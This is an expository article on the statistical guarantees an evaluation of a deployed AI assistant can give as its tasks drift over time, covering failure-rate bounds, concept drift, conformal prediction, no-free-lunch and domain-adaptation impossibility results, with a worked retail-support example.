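# What an evaluation can guarantee when an AI system's tasks change over time

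## What an evaluation measures, and what changes after release

An evaluation of an AI system is a test from which people infer how the system will do on tasks outside the test. An evaluator collects tasks, lets the system attempt them, scores the results and reports a rate of success or failure. If the system is already in use, the obvious tasks to collect are the ones its users are sending it now. But those tasks change as new customers arrive, seasons change and rules are revised, and an answer that was right in March may be wrong in June. How much can a result from one period guarantee about later ones?

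Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have given four different answers. The strictest is that a past result guarantees nothing about the future without an assumption about how the tasks change. Some researchers assume a limit on the change from one period to the next and derive a bound that loosens over time. Others guarantee a long-run average instead of the result in any single period, and their guarantees hold for any sequence of tasks. A fourth group makes no forecast and keeps testing. All four approaches use the same few quantities.

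### The failure rate and its estimate

Consider a fixed system: one version of a model, with the same instructions, tools and computing budget throughout. Its working life divides into periods, say weeks. The task distribution in week t, written μ_t, consists of the probabilities with which different tasks reach the system in that week. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, supplies the other definitions in the course of a theoretical argument that no system is "general" except relative to some task distribution. A task, in his scheme, is a pair: a situation for the system to deal with, and a rule for scoring what it does. The failure set F contains the tasks on which the system scores below a stated threshold. The failure rate is the probability that μ_t gives to that set:

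r_t = μ_t(F)

(If the system answers the same question differently from one run to the next, the random element can count as part of the task, so that each task still either lies in F or does not.)

An operator cannot observe r_t directly and has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support assistant and will tolerate a failure rate of at most 5%. It draws 400 tasks at random from this week's work, scores the assistant's answers and finds 8 failures, so it estimates r_t at 2%. The true rate may be higher, because the sample may contain unusually few failures by chance. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 400 would contain 8 or fewer failures about 15% of the time. If it were 5%, fewer than two samples in a thousand would contain so few. The probability of 8 or fewer failures falls to 5% when the true rate is 3.58%, so 3.58% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on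 the failure rate (the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound). This is below the 5% limit, so the assistant passes for this week.

The 95% refers to the method, not to any single bound. If the operator drew many samples of 400 from the same week's distribution and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true r_t. This holds only if the 400 tasks are drawn at random from all the week's work, rather than from, say, the conversations that customers complained about, and if the answers are scored correctly. Because the calculation assumes nothing about next week, the bound applies only to the week that was sampled.

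### How the tasks change

Suppose that 90% of the assistant's tasks are questions about orders, on which it fails 1% of the time, and the other 10% are refund requests, on which it fails 11% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 2%. If the share of refund requests doubles to 20%, the failure rate rises to 3%, and at a share of 40% it reaches the operator's limit of 5%. The assistant is still as good at each kind of task as it was before. The failure rate rises because μ_t has shifted towards F, while F is unchanged.

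The usual measure of such a move is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one set of tasks. It is written d(μ, ν) = sup |μ(A) − ν(A)|, where the supremum is over all sets of tasks A. When refund requests go from 10% to 20% of the work, and the mix within each kind stays the same, the distance is 0.10, and the two weeks differ most on the set of refund requests. The failure set is also a set of tasks, so the failure rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance. In this case the failure rate changed by one percentage point, but it could have changed by as much as ten. The distance always gives the worst case because it does not depend on which tasks the system fails.

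Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change concept drift. The term goes back at least to *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986), which lists it as a key word and describes STAGGER, a program that revised what it had learned as the world changed. Schlimmer and Granger's examples were a fox whose prey changes colour with the season and weather signs that stop predicting rain after a volcanic eruption. They already saw that the central difficulty for a learner is deciding whether a wrong prediction is due to noise or to the start of a real change.

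The modern definition of concept drift is broader than the name suggests. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) counts as drift any change between two points in time in the joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct answer. This covers at least three things that can happen to the retailer's assistant.

The inputs may change while the right answer to each input stays the same, which is called covariate shift or virtual drift. For example, more customers may write about refunds, or they may begin to write in another language.

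How often each answer is correct may change. After a faulty batch of kettles, a larger share of refund requests should be approved, even though valid and invalid requests each read as they did before. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call this prior probability shift and use the term only for problems in which the answer causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

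The correct answer to a given input may also change, which most authors call real drift or concept shift. Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader of property news who has bought a house and now wants a holiday. The same articles keep coming, but different ones are relevant. Suppose the retailer cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. A refund request on day 20 should now be refused. If a quarter of refund requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, the new rule affects 2.5% of all work, and if the assistant keeps applying the old rule, its failure rate rises from 2% to about 4%.

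In this last case, the incoming messages look just as they did before the rule changed, so no statistic of the inputs will reveal the problem. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting a change in p(y|x) typically requires labelled data, meaning inputs for which someone has established the right answer, and that this limits what drift detectors (programs that raise an alarm when incoming data or error rates change) can do without labels.

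Majumdar's definition of a task includes the scoring rule, so "refund on day 20, right answer yes" and "refund on day 20, right answer no" are two different tasks. The retailer's new policy moves probability from one to the other. Under this definition, all three kinds of drift are changes in μ_t, and F stays fixed as long as the system does.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that some authors required p(y|x) to stay constant under covariate shift, while at least one defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x). Their own definition of concept shift requires p(x) to stay constant in problems where the input determines the answer, whereas Gama and colleagues allow real drift with or without a change in the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which p(x) and p(y|x) both change, partly because they thought it rarer and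 partly because they considered it impossible to solve. They were writing about repairing a classifier. Measuring a failure rate is easier, because a fresh random sample with correct scores gives a valid bound on r_t whichever components have changed.

The right repair depends on what caused the drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the data-generating process has changed, because different causes can produce the same change in the joint distribution p(x, y). In one of its examples, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as it always did. Someone who cannot observe severity cannot distinguish this from a real change in the treatment's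 effect from the records alone. Similarly, an operator may see refund decisions going wrong and blame a policy change when the cause is that a different group of customers has started writing in.

Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* gives each drift a starting point, an end point and a width, which is the distance between them. Sudden drift has width zero, as when the return period changes at midnight or, in an example from Gama and colleagues, a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while as the new one slowly takes over. Many researchers separate this from incremental drift, where the pattern passes through intermediate states, as when a sensor wears out. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives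 the example of payment fraudsters who move little by little from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. In recurring drift, an old pattern comes back, as refund requests do every January. A single freak event that leaves the distribution unchanged is not drift.

How long a test result stays useful depends on how the tasks change. After a sudden change, last Friday's evaluation may be useless by Monday. Slow change leaves time to notice it. When changes recur, an evaluation from last January may be a better guide to this January than one from December. Gama and colleagues remark that many adaptive methods assume sudden changes that never recur, while real data often show a mixture of these patterns.

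### Changes in the system and in its judges

Drift is a change in the work, but a change in the system can produce the same symptoms. The developer may ship a new model version, the operator may edit the instructions, a search tool may go offline, or someone may halve the computing budget. In Majumdar's notation, the failure set F depends on the agent, its resource budget and the threshold, so any of these changes can give a different F. A bound from the previous week then applies only to the old system, even if the customers and their questions are the same.

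The scoring may change too. A person or another language model judges each answer, and judges differ in strictness. Suppose the operator switches to a judge that wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures. The recorded failure rate rises from 2% to about 3%, the same increase as when the share of refund requests doubled. Passing bad answers is a worse mistake. If the retailer shortens its return period and nobody updates the judge's answer key, the judge will keep passing answers that approve refunds on day 20, and the recorded rate will stay near 2% while the true rate is about 4%.

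An operator can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. To isolate the effect of the update, they can run the old and new versions of the assistant on the same stored tasks with the same judge. To isolate the effect of changing the judge, they can have the old and new judges score the same stored answers. The rest of the change in scores is due to drift, provided that someone has checked the answer key against current policy.

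### Three guarantees that sound alike

If the operator tests every week and keeps the system and the judge fixed, the sentence "we are 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%" can express three claims of very different strength.

A pointwise guarantee means that the bound computed from a given week's sample is at or above that week's r_t with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the distribution has changed completely since the week before, because each week's bound uses only that week's data.

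A sequence-wide guarantee from fresh data still uses a new sample each week, but the 95% is now the probability that all the weekly bounds are correct at once.

A sequence-wide guarantee based only on past data is a forecast. The operator uses the samples collected so far to claim that the failure rate will stay below some figure in weeks that haven't been sampled yet.

Pointwise guarantees from fresh data weaken when they are combined into a guarantee for all weeks. If twenty weeks each have a 95% bound and the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty bounds hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The operator should expect about one of the twenty to be false. If the errors are not independent, perhaps because the weekly samples overlap or one batch of human labels serves several weeks, even 36% is not guaranteed. In the worst case, exactly one bound is false every time, in a week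 that nobody can predict, so the twenty bounds never all hold even though each one holds with probability 95%.

The remedy is to divide the permitted 5% of error among the weeks. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, even if they are dependent. Each of twenty bounds at the 99.75% level is false with probability at most 0.25%, so the probability that any of them is false is at most 5%, and all twenty hold together with probability at least 95%. This makes each week's bound looser. Eight failures in 400 give a bound of 3.58% at the 95% level and 4.86% at the 99.75% level, which is just under the operator's limit. Nine failures would give 5.2%, which is over it. An operator who needed only pointwise guarantees could have accepted up to twelve failures.

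If the assistant is to run indefinitely, the weekly error allowance has to shrink, because any fixed allowance eventually adds up to more than 5%. One allowance that works is 5% divided by t(t + 1) in week t, which gives 2.5% in the first week, 0.83% in the second and 0.42% in the third. Since 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), each term cancels part of the one before, and the infinite series sums to exactly 5%. The bounds for all weeks therefore hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

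The weekly test gets harder to pass. In week 4, when the allowance is 0.25%, eight failures in 400 tasks give a bound of 4.86%. From week 5, the same result no longer gives a bound under 5%, and by week 20 the bound is 6.0%. But the sample needs to grow only slowly to compensate. In week 20, sixteen failures in 800 tasks, the same 2% failure rate, give a bound of about 4.5%. The calculation requires no assumption about how μ_t changes from week to week.

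An operator cannot forecast the failure rate for future weeks by setting a smaller error allowance, because there is no data from those weeks. A guarantee about them requires an assumption that ties future task distributions to past ones. A sample drawn on Friday supports a bound on the failure rate for that week, since the assistant has already handled most of its tasks. But deciding whether to leave the assistant running on Monday requires a forecast, because no one has sampled next week's tasks.

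### What "distribution-free" means

Many statistical guarantees are called "distribution-free", which can wrongly suggest that they still hold when tasks change after release. The best known come from conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers with each prediction and controls how often the set misses the true one. In a simple version, an analyst fits a predictive model on part of the data and records the size of its errors on the rest. With 399 recorded errors and a target of including the true answer 95% of the time, the analyst uses the 380th smallest error as the margin on either side of the next prediction.

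If the next case comes from the same source as the 399, its error is equally likely to take any of the 400 places when all the errors are ranked, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 380. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds for independent draws from any distribution, however badly the model fits and however small the sample.

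"Any distribution" means any single unknown distribution shared by all the data, including the case still to come. The theorem requires only exchangeability, which is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from a common distribution. *Model-free generalized fiducial inference* (2023) defines observations as exchangeable if rearranging them in any order leaves their joint probability the same. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. The retailer's operator creates exchangeability by drawing 400 tasks at random from this week's log, so the sampled and unsampled tasks could have swapped places. Next week's tasks were not in that log, so the random draw does not make them exchangeable with the sample.

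The binomial bound of 3.58% is distribution-free in the same limited sense. It holds for any μ_t, but only for draws from that μ_t. The term "distribution-free" does not imply a much stronger guarantee for any sequence of distributions μ_1, μ_2, μ_3 and so on.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) ran standard conformal prediction on a record of electricity use in Australia, aiming for 90% of the prediction intervals to contain the true value. For a substantial period, the share that did fell far below 90%. The theorem's condition had failed because the later observations came from a different distribution than the earlier ones.

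## The view that nothing is guaranteed without an assumption about the sequence

On Friday the retailer's operator has 8 failures in 400 tasks and an upper bound of 3.58% on the week's failure rate. The operator would like a bound for next week before leaving the assistant on for Monday. On the strictest of the four views, which a short proof supports, no calculation from the existing records can give one, however many tasks the operator has scored.

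### Two futures with the same past

Suppose the assistant fails on at least one possible task, b. Let today be the end of week T, and let two sequences of task distributions have the same μ_1, …, μ_T. In the steady sequence, every later week has the same distribution as week T. In the broken sequence, every task from week T + 1 onwards is b, so the failure rate in those weeks is 100%.

All the operator's records come from weeks 1 to T. The distributions in those weeks are the same in both sequences, so any given set of records is exactly as probable under one as under the other. Now let U be an upper bound on next week's failure rate, computed from the records by any method at all, and suppose that it is valid with 95% probability whatever happens:

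P(r_{T+1} ≤ U) ≥ 0.95 for every sequence μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, …

In the broken sequence, r_{T+1} is 100%, so U must be 100% with probability at least 95%. U depends only on the records, which have the same probabilities in the steady sequence, so U must also be 100% with probability at least 95% when nothing changes.

Allowing the bound to be wrong 5% of the time does not help. A valid procedure can output a figure below 100% at most 5% of the time, and a procedure that ignores the records can already do that by outputting 100% nineteen times in twenty and 0% otherwise. A larger sample does not help either, because the proof applies even when μ_1, …, μ_T are known exactly. A similar argument applies to lower bounds. If the assistant handles some task correctly, a third sequence can consist of that task alone from Monday on, which forces any valid lower bound down to 0%.

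For the retailer, the broken sequence would be a week in which every message is a refund request on day 20, the return period has just fallen to 14 days, and the assistant still applies the old rule. Nobody expects such a week, but milder sequences can also make the forecast wrong. If refund requests jump from 10% to 50% of the work, the failure rate is 6%, and a bound that is valid for that sequence must be 6% or higher at least 95% of the time. In general, a forecast has to cover the worst continuation that the operator has not ruled out.

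By the same reasoning, an assumption about the sequence can make a guarantee possible. Suppose the operator assumes that only the balance between order questions and refund requests can change, while the mix within each kind stays the same. The assistant fails on 1% of order questions and 11% of refund requests, so even a week of only refund requests would have a failure rate of 11%. That figure, plus a margin for sampling error in the two rates, is a valid forecast for every sequence that fits the assumption. To forecast a rate below 5%, the operator must also assume that refund requests stay below 40% of the work.

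It is reasonable to give the broken sequence almost no probability, but that judgement relies on knowledge of customers and shops that the 400 scores do not contain. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1% chance of an upheaval next week and otherwise expects this week's distribution to continue. Before drawing the sample, the operator can expect this week's bound to hold next week with a probability of at least 94%. If the operator instead puts the chance of an upheaval at 30%, the same data guarantee a probability of only about 67%.

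The proof concerns a fixed system and a claim about a particular later week, so it does not apply to methods that adjust after each outcome and guarantee only a long-run average.

### Majumdar's version

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint from January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion through a definition. It holds that a claim of competence has no definite meaning until it specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a scoring method and a resource budget. One of the paper's axioms, breadth, requires the system to reach a threshold score with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 5%, this is the retailer's requirement that the failure rate be no higher than 5%.

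The main construction is a mixture. Take the current distribution μ and a failing task b, and replace a fraction η of the work with b:

μ′ = (1 − η)μ + ηβ, where β puts all its weight on b.

The new distribution μ′ is within total variation distance η of the old distribution μ, and it gives the failure set a probability of at least η. If η is larger than the tolerated failure rate, the claim of breadth fails under μ′ even if it held under μ. Majumdar concludes from this result, Theorem 6.2, that competence is fragile.

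Theorem 6.4 shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the highest expected score that can be guaranteed without assuming a distribution is the score on the worst task. The expected score is an average of the task scores, so it cannot fall below the lowest one, and it equals the lowest when the distribution puts all its weight on that task. If the assistant scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a single failing task on the list reduces the guarantee to 0.

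Majumdar discusses change over time only in an appendix of examples. Section 11.4 considers a sequence of distributions over a fixed family of tasks. Majumdar states there that the paper's results apply to each period separately, and that no distribution-independent guarantee is available across the sequence. The paper gives no separate proof of this remark, and Majumdar says the appendix contains no new theorems.

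Whether the remark is true depends on what "guarantee" means. The two-futures proof shows that, without restricting the sequence, no one can promise a fixed level of performance above that of the worst task for all future weeks. But an operator who draws a fresh sample every week and shrinks the error allowance over time can obtain bounds for the whole sequence that all hold at once with probability at least 95%. These bounds require no assumption about the sequence, so the remark is wrong if it is meant to exclude them.

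### Where the theorems claim too much

The theorem requires η to exceed the tolerated failure rate, which for the retailer means a shift of more than five percentage points, so it does not support Majumdar's statement that "arbitrarily small" shifts in the task distribution can overturn a claim of competence. The exact requirement is a little weaker. The failure rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance, so an assistant that fails 2% of the time against a limit of 5% is safe from any shift smaller than three points. A shift of slightly more than three points can overturn the claim if it moves work entirely from tasks the assistant handles correctly to tasks on which it fails. Arbitrarily small shifts can do so only when the system is exactly at its limit.

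Theorem 6.5 has a more serious flaw. The theorem concerns robustness to altered tasks, such as the same customer messages with spelling mistakes added. The axiom requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the alteration lowers the score by no more than a permitted amount. According to the theorem, this requirement fails whenever the alteration lowers the score by more than that amount on any set of tasks with positive probability. But suppose δ is 5% and the spelling mistakes exceed the limit on 2% of tasks. The requirement still holds, because the other 98% are within the limit and only 95% need to be. The proof relies on the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only when δ is zero.

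Theorem 6.6 bears most directly on evaluation. For any sample size, and any rule that turns the sample into a verdict, there are two distributions, one under which the system is competent and one under which it is incompetent, such that the rule's probabilities of giving the correct verdict add up to at most 1. Under at least one of them, the rule is therefore no more reliable than a coin toss.

The proof does not establish this. It compares, for instance, a distribution without failing tasks to a mixture in which a failing task makes up more than the tolerated share. These are easy to tell apart, because if the failing task makes up 6% of the mixture, only about two in a hundred billion samples of 400 tasks will miss it. The inequality in the proof then limits the sum of the two probabilities to just under 2, which rules out almost nothing because two probabilities can never add up to more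 than 2.

The worst-case result does hold for a better choice of distributions. Suppose the failure rate is 5.00% under one and 5.01% under the other, with a total variation distance of 0.01 percentage points between them. With samples of 400, the probability of passing the system can differ by at most four percentage points between the two, whatever rule the operator uses. A rule that correctly passes the first system 95% of the time will therefore wrongly pass the second at least 91% of the time. As the second rate moves closer to 5%, the difference shrinks towards zero, so no rule can keep its error probability below any fixed figure under one half for all distributions.

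This difficulty arises whenever a measured quantity lies almost exactly on a limit, and it largely disappears if the operator allows a margin. Suppose the operator wants to distinguish a failure rate of at most 5% from one of at least 10%, and passes the assistant when fewer than 7.5% of sampled tasks fail. The verdict can then be wrong only if the sample's failure rate misses the true rate by at least 2.5 percentage points in one direction. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to stray far from its expected value, bounds the probability of this by exp(−2n × 0.025²) for n tasks. The bound falls below 5% at about 2,400 tasks, but it is conservative, and a direct calculation with the binomial distribution gives roughly 400.

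The 2,400 tasks are enough to answer the question for any single fixed distribution. The operator's weekly claims therefore still hold, because a fresh random sample with correct scores supports a distribution-free bound in every period. Only the forecast fails, and no number of tasks can fix it. Majumdar's errors do not affect this conclusion, because the two-futures proof uses none of the faulty steps. The preprint seems to have no published reply so far.

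### A system with no failing task

The proof needs a task on which the system fails. If the failure set is empty, the failure rate is zero under every distribution, and a forecast of 0% is valid for all sequences. (Majumdar's corollary to Theorem 6.4 overlooks this case when it denies that any system can exceed a fixed level under all distributions. A system whose worst score is above the level does so.)

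Testing a sample of tasks cannot show that there are no tasks a system would fail. If the retailer's assistant passed all 400 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.75%, and that bound would apply only to that week. To establish a failure rate of zero for all weeks, the operator would have to run the assistant on every possible task, which is feasible if the list is short, or prove mathematically that it answers every possible input correctly.

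The definition of a task also creates an obstacle, because the same message counts as a different task when its right answer changes. An assistant that receives only the message cannot answer a refund request on day 20 correctly under both the old policy and the new one. So if the policy may change, the failure set can be empty only if the system also receives the current policy. A small program that compares the purchase date with the current return period could meet that condition, and a programmer could prove it correct for all dates. To prove the same for an assistant that answers free-form messages, someone would first have to define the right answer to every message a customer could write.

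In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably. For unlimited inputs, one of the obstacles is Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Majumdar uses the same theorem to argue that no procedure can certify general intelligence. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but someone may still prove a particular program correct, especially if its designers built it with a proof in mind. The theorem also does not apply when both the list of tasks and the computing budget are finite, since one can then run the system on each task until the budget runs out and check the results.

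### No-free-lunch theorems

The idea that data alone cannot justify a prediction is much older than Majumdar's paper. Philosophers associate it with David Hume's argument that past regularities do not logically guarantee future ones. In machine learning, it took the form of the "no-free-lunch" theorems of the 1990s.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares algorithms by their error on cases outside the training set. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, the first does better under as many possible truths as the second does. This holds even when one algorithm chooses the method with the lowest error in cross-validation (testing on parts of the data held back from training) and the other chooses the method with the highest. A low error rate on a large training set does not by itself make a low error elsewhere probable, even if the learner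 is simple. In a forerunner of this paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert concluded that anyone who uses such a learner in practice implicitly makes an assumption about the physical universe.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the counting with bowls of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, a learner predicts from the previous days whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learning algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error of one half.

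But this result depends mostly on the equal weighting. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, weighting all sequences equally amounts to assuming that earlier days carry no information about later ones, which makes learning impossible. Wolpert put the burden of proof on users of an algorithm, who would have to show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden lies with whoever posits a uniform distribution, or any other distribution, over possible worlds.

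They keep a weaker statement that needs no weighting. For any algorithm whose only input is data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. The two-futures proof establishes a claim of this weaker kind. It assigns no probability to the broken sequence and does not average over sequences, so the criticism of Wolpert's uniform distribution does not apply to it.

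Sterkenburg and Grünwald also explain why the weaker statement need not lead to general scepticism. Many standard learning methods take both data and a model of which patterns are possible, and learning theory justifies the methods relative to that model. The user has to defend the model for the problem at hand but does not need a general principle that the world is orderly. Similarly, the retailer's operator assumes only that refunds will stay below 40% of the work, and can compare that assumption with the records of previous Januaries and the company's plans for its returns policy.

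### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

A second line of work, on domain adaptation, is closer to the problem of drift. A learner has labelled examples from one distribution, the source, and must make predictions on another, the target, from which it has only unlabelled inputs. The retailer would be in this situation if it had scored last month's refund requests but not this month's.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make domain adaptation succeed: covariate shift (each input keeps its right answer), a small distance between the source and target inputs, and the existence of one rule, from a class known to the learner, that works well on both. They proved that covariate shift together with only one of the other two is not enough.

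One of their constructions applies the two-futures argument to unseen answers instead of unseen weeks. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source uses only the odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always 0. The target uses only the even-numbered points, where the right answer is always 1 in one version and always 0 in the other. Both versions satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both source and target. The learner gets the same data in either version, so whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two versions add up to 100%. In at least one version, its error is therefore 50% or more with a probability of at least one half, however large its samples are.

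Ben-David and colleagues compare only the probabilities of intervals in this construction. The odd and even points count as close because every interval contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest possible, since they share no points. The construction therefore does not contradict the rule that a small total variation distance keeps the change in the failure rate small.

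Ben-David and colleagues also cast doubt on the popular remedy of giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. They describe two problems that a learner can't distinguish from the available data, because both have the same source data and the same target inputs. In the first, re-weighting brings the error on the target down towards zero, while a learner that ignores the target inputs gets almost everything wrong. The second reverses the target answers, so re-weighting fails almost completely and the learner that ignores the target inputs does very well.

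These theorems are about training a predictor, but the same difficulty affects the evaluation of an existing one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that, if a classifier can be any function, its accuracy on an unlabelled target can be estimated exactly when the assumptions about the shift, the labelled source data and the target inputs together leave only one possibility for the target's right answers. No estimation method therefore works for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for prediction sets that must be reliable for each class of answer separately. More unlabelled inputs describe the target inputs better, but they cannot show which of the sets of right answers compatible with the data and assumptions is the true one. Guarantees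 under covariate shift and similar assumptions are consistent with this, because each assumption excludes some of those sets before anyone collects a label.

Researchers disagree about how discouraging such results are. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that readers have drawn too broad a conclusion from a hardness proof by Ben-David and co-authors. The proof translates another hard problem into domain adaptation, and according to the 2018 paper it has no bearing on problems that a learner could solve efficiently without the shift.

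Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility theorems all assume that the learner has no labelled examples from the target. The operator who scores a fresh sample each week has such examples for that week, but cannot have any for future weeks.

One combination of assumptions does suffice for those weeks. Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any rule in the class, the error rates on the source and the target differ by at most λ + d. The term d is the distance between the two sets of inputs, and λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in the class can achieve. The operator can estimate d from unlabelled inputs once they have arrived, but λ depends on the new right answers, so without labels the operator has to assume a limit on it.

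## The view that limited drift gives a bound that loosens with time

An operator who is willing to rule out sudden upheavals can turn Friday's result into a forecast. Suppose the task distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most Δ from one week to the next. The failure rate cannot change by more than that distance, so

|r_{t+1} − r_t| = |μ_{t+1}(F) − μ_t(F)| ≤ d(μ_{t+1}, μ_t) ≤ Δ.

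Over h weeks the changes add up to at most hΔ, which gives the forecast

r_{t+h} ≤ r_t + hΔ.

The retailer's upper bound for this week is 3.58%, and its limit is 5%. If the drift limit Δ is 0.2 percentage points a week, the bound rises to 4.98% after seven weeks and 5.18% after eight, so the evaluation covers seven weeks. All these forecasts hold simultaneously with 95% probability. They can fail only if this week's bound or the drift limit is wrong, so the operator does not have to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the weeks.

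The same assumption cannot support a tighter bound, because each week 0.2% of the work could move from tasks that the assistant handles to tasks on which it fails. Most real changes raise the failure rate by less than the bound allows. If refund requests grow by two percentage points of the work each week and displace order questions, the total variation distance is two points, but the failure rate rises by only 0.2 points, since the assistant fails on 11% of refund requests and 1% of order questions. If an operator set Δ at two points to allow for this growth, the bound would use up the whole margin in the first week.

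A limit of 0.2 points also excludes the new returns policy, which moved 2.5% of the work overnight. An operator who expects one such change but does not know when it will happen could instead cap the total movement over a quarter, much as researchers in online learning do with "variation budgets". A cap of 2.5 points gives a bound of 6.08% for every week of the quarter, which is too high for this retailer.

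### Limiting ratios instead of differences

The additive bound is almost useless for rare failures. Suppose the assistant might occasionally reveal another customer's address. The operator checks 300,000 tasks, finds no such case and obtains a 95% upper bound of 0.001%. With a drift limit of 0.2 percentage points, next week's bound is 0.201%, about 200 times as high.

A limit on ratios does better. Assume that no task becomes more than Γ times as likely from one week to the next, so that μ_{t+1}(A) ≤ Γμ_t(A) for every set of tasks A. Applying this to the failure set h times gives

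r_{t+h} ≤ Γ^h r_t.

If Γ is 1.05, the bound on revealed addresses is only 0.0014% after seven weeks. For ordinary failures, the bound rises from 3.58% to 4.80% in six weeks and passes 5% in the seventh, so the operator gets almost the same cover as before.

The ratio limit does this while allowing more movement overall. With Γ at 1.05, the total variation distance can be as large as 1 − 1/Γ, or 4.8 percentage points a week. But the movement has to be spread out, because a set of tasks that made up 0.001% of the work cannot suddenly make up much more.

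For the same reason, a ratio limit rules out any task that previously had probability zero. Under the old returns policy, the task "refund on day 20, right answer no" had probability zero, so no ratio limit would allow it to rise to 2.5%. An operator can allow for some new work by adding a term η, so that μ_{t+1}(A) ≤ Γμ_t(A) + η and therefore r_{t+1} ≤ Γr_t + η. But if η is even 0.1%, next week's bound on revealed addresses is 0.101%, nearly all of it from η. A useful forecast of rare failures therefore needs a very small η.

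### How much past data to pool

Drift also affects the estimate of the current failure rate. For a smaller operator who can score only 100 tasks a week, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) can be as large as 5 points, which happens when the true failure rate is 50%. Pooling the last five weeks reduces it to 2.2 points, but the older tasks come from older distributions. If the failure rate can drift by up to 0.5 points a week, last week's rate may differ from the current one by 0.5 points, and the rate four weeks ago by 2 points. Averaged over the five weeks, this gives a bias of up to 1 point.

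| Weeks pooled | Largest standard error (points) | Largest drift bias (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 4.75 | 5.9 |

With n tasks a week and k weeks pooled, the sum is

1/(2√(nk)) + (k − 1)Δ/2.

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, k = (4nΔ²)^(−1/3), which is 4.6 weeks here. With this window, the total error is about 0.94 × (Δ/n)^(1/3), less a small correction of Δ/2, so it grows roughly as the cube root of the drift. Halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks a week, compared with four times without drift, because the best window shortens as the number of weekly tasks grows.

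The best window also depends on the failure rate. At a rate of 2%, the standard error from 100 tasks is only 1.4 points, so the operator should pool two weeks instead of five. In every case the result applies to the current week, and a forecast for h weeks ahead must add hΔ to the bound.

### The theory of learning from drifting distributions

The cube root first appeared in work on learners whose task changes over time. The operator estimates the error rate of one fixed system, whereas a learner chooses among many rules and needs reliable estimates for all of them at once. The usual measure of how rich a class of rules is is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. With one example per period, the statistical error is of order √(d/k) and the drift error is of order kΔ. Balancing the two gives a total error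 of order (dΔ)^(1/3).

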